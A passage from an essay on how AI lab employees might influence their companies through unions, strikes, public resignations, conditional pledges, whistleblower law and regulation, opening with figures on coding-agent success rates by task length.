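| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that delivers models to users. During a strike, a lab could therefore monitor its current training more easily than it could build new systems. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

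As agents take over routine work, the tasks they cannot do will increasingly limit how fast research moves. The few people who do those tasks may become more powerful even as most of their colleagues lose leverage. That would be a problem for a US union, because some of these people may lead teams and count as supervisors or managers, whom labor law excludes. Many ordinary programmers may already have less leverage. According to Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), tech workers have lost much of the power they held a few years ago, especially because of AI.

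DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they should unionize now, before companies claim that AI can replace researchers too. If employees in the United States won an election in early 2027 and took 15 months to negotiate a first contract, it would begin in mid-2028, after OpenAI's target date. A three-year contract would protect them until mid-2031, but they might be unable to threaten an effective strike when it expired. They could prepare by seeking terms that do not depend on a later strike, such as severance or shares they receive immediately.

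### Other ways to influence a lab

Resigning publicly is faster than forming a union. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." His post drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Coxon also wrote that a private company's employees should not be the ones to start such a gamble (*AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*, The Pioneer, 2026).

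Employees who resign give up their influence inside the company, and a series of resignations can remove the people most likely to object next time. According to Fortune (2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that departures had decimated the company's staff working on long-term safety.

A *conditional pledge* is meant to avoid that by committing people to act only if enough others do. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, asks researchers to promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough employees at every leading lab sign. A website would show how many had signed at each lab but hide their names until the condition was met. The numbers could influence governments even if nobody stopped work.

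The proposal's weakness is that every lab must take part. If the threshold were 100 people at each of seven labs, one lab with only 99 signatures would block the whole plan, even if thousands had signed elsewhere. The proposal includes Chinese labs, whose staff might face greater risks for joining. Many researchers in the US depend on work visas, and some would have only 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. US labor law would probably not protect employees who kept working but refused to do capability research.

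Abu Baker proposes a strike of two weeks to a month across the labs, during which researchers would lobby for an international pause. He wants safety researchers to join, and thinks a strike would have considerable impact even if only they took part. A strike by safety researchers alone could backfire, because the labs might continue building models with fewer people checking them.

*Staff groups without recognition*, like the Alphabet Workers Union, can start immediately and raise any subject, but employers do not have to bargain with them. One such group, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, demands working groups of non-managers with "significant ownership" over whether and how their parts of the company use AI. These groups are useful for finding out what colleagues think and publicizing concerns.

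Whistleblower law protects individual employees whether or not most of their colleagues agree with them. It suits safety concerns better than objections to military use, because it generally covers reports of danger or lawbreaking, and a military contract that an employee objects to may be neither illegal nor unusually dangerous. It also depends on an authority that will act on the report. A union contract can add protection for warnings made inside the company and help an employee pay for her legal case.

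*Regulation* deals best with the problem of rivals, because one rule can bind every lab in the country, including those without unions. OpenAI itself says the law should require companies to report publicly on their progress toward self-improving AI. For military use, legislation also answers the democratic objection, since elected representatives would set the limits. But Congress may take years to act or choose weak rules, and a national law does not bind foreign labs. A union can bargain in the meantime, and its members can tell legislators which tests a lab skips when it is in a hurry.
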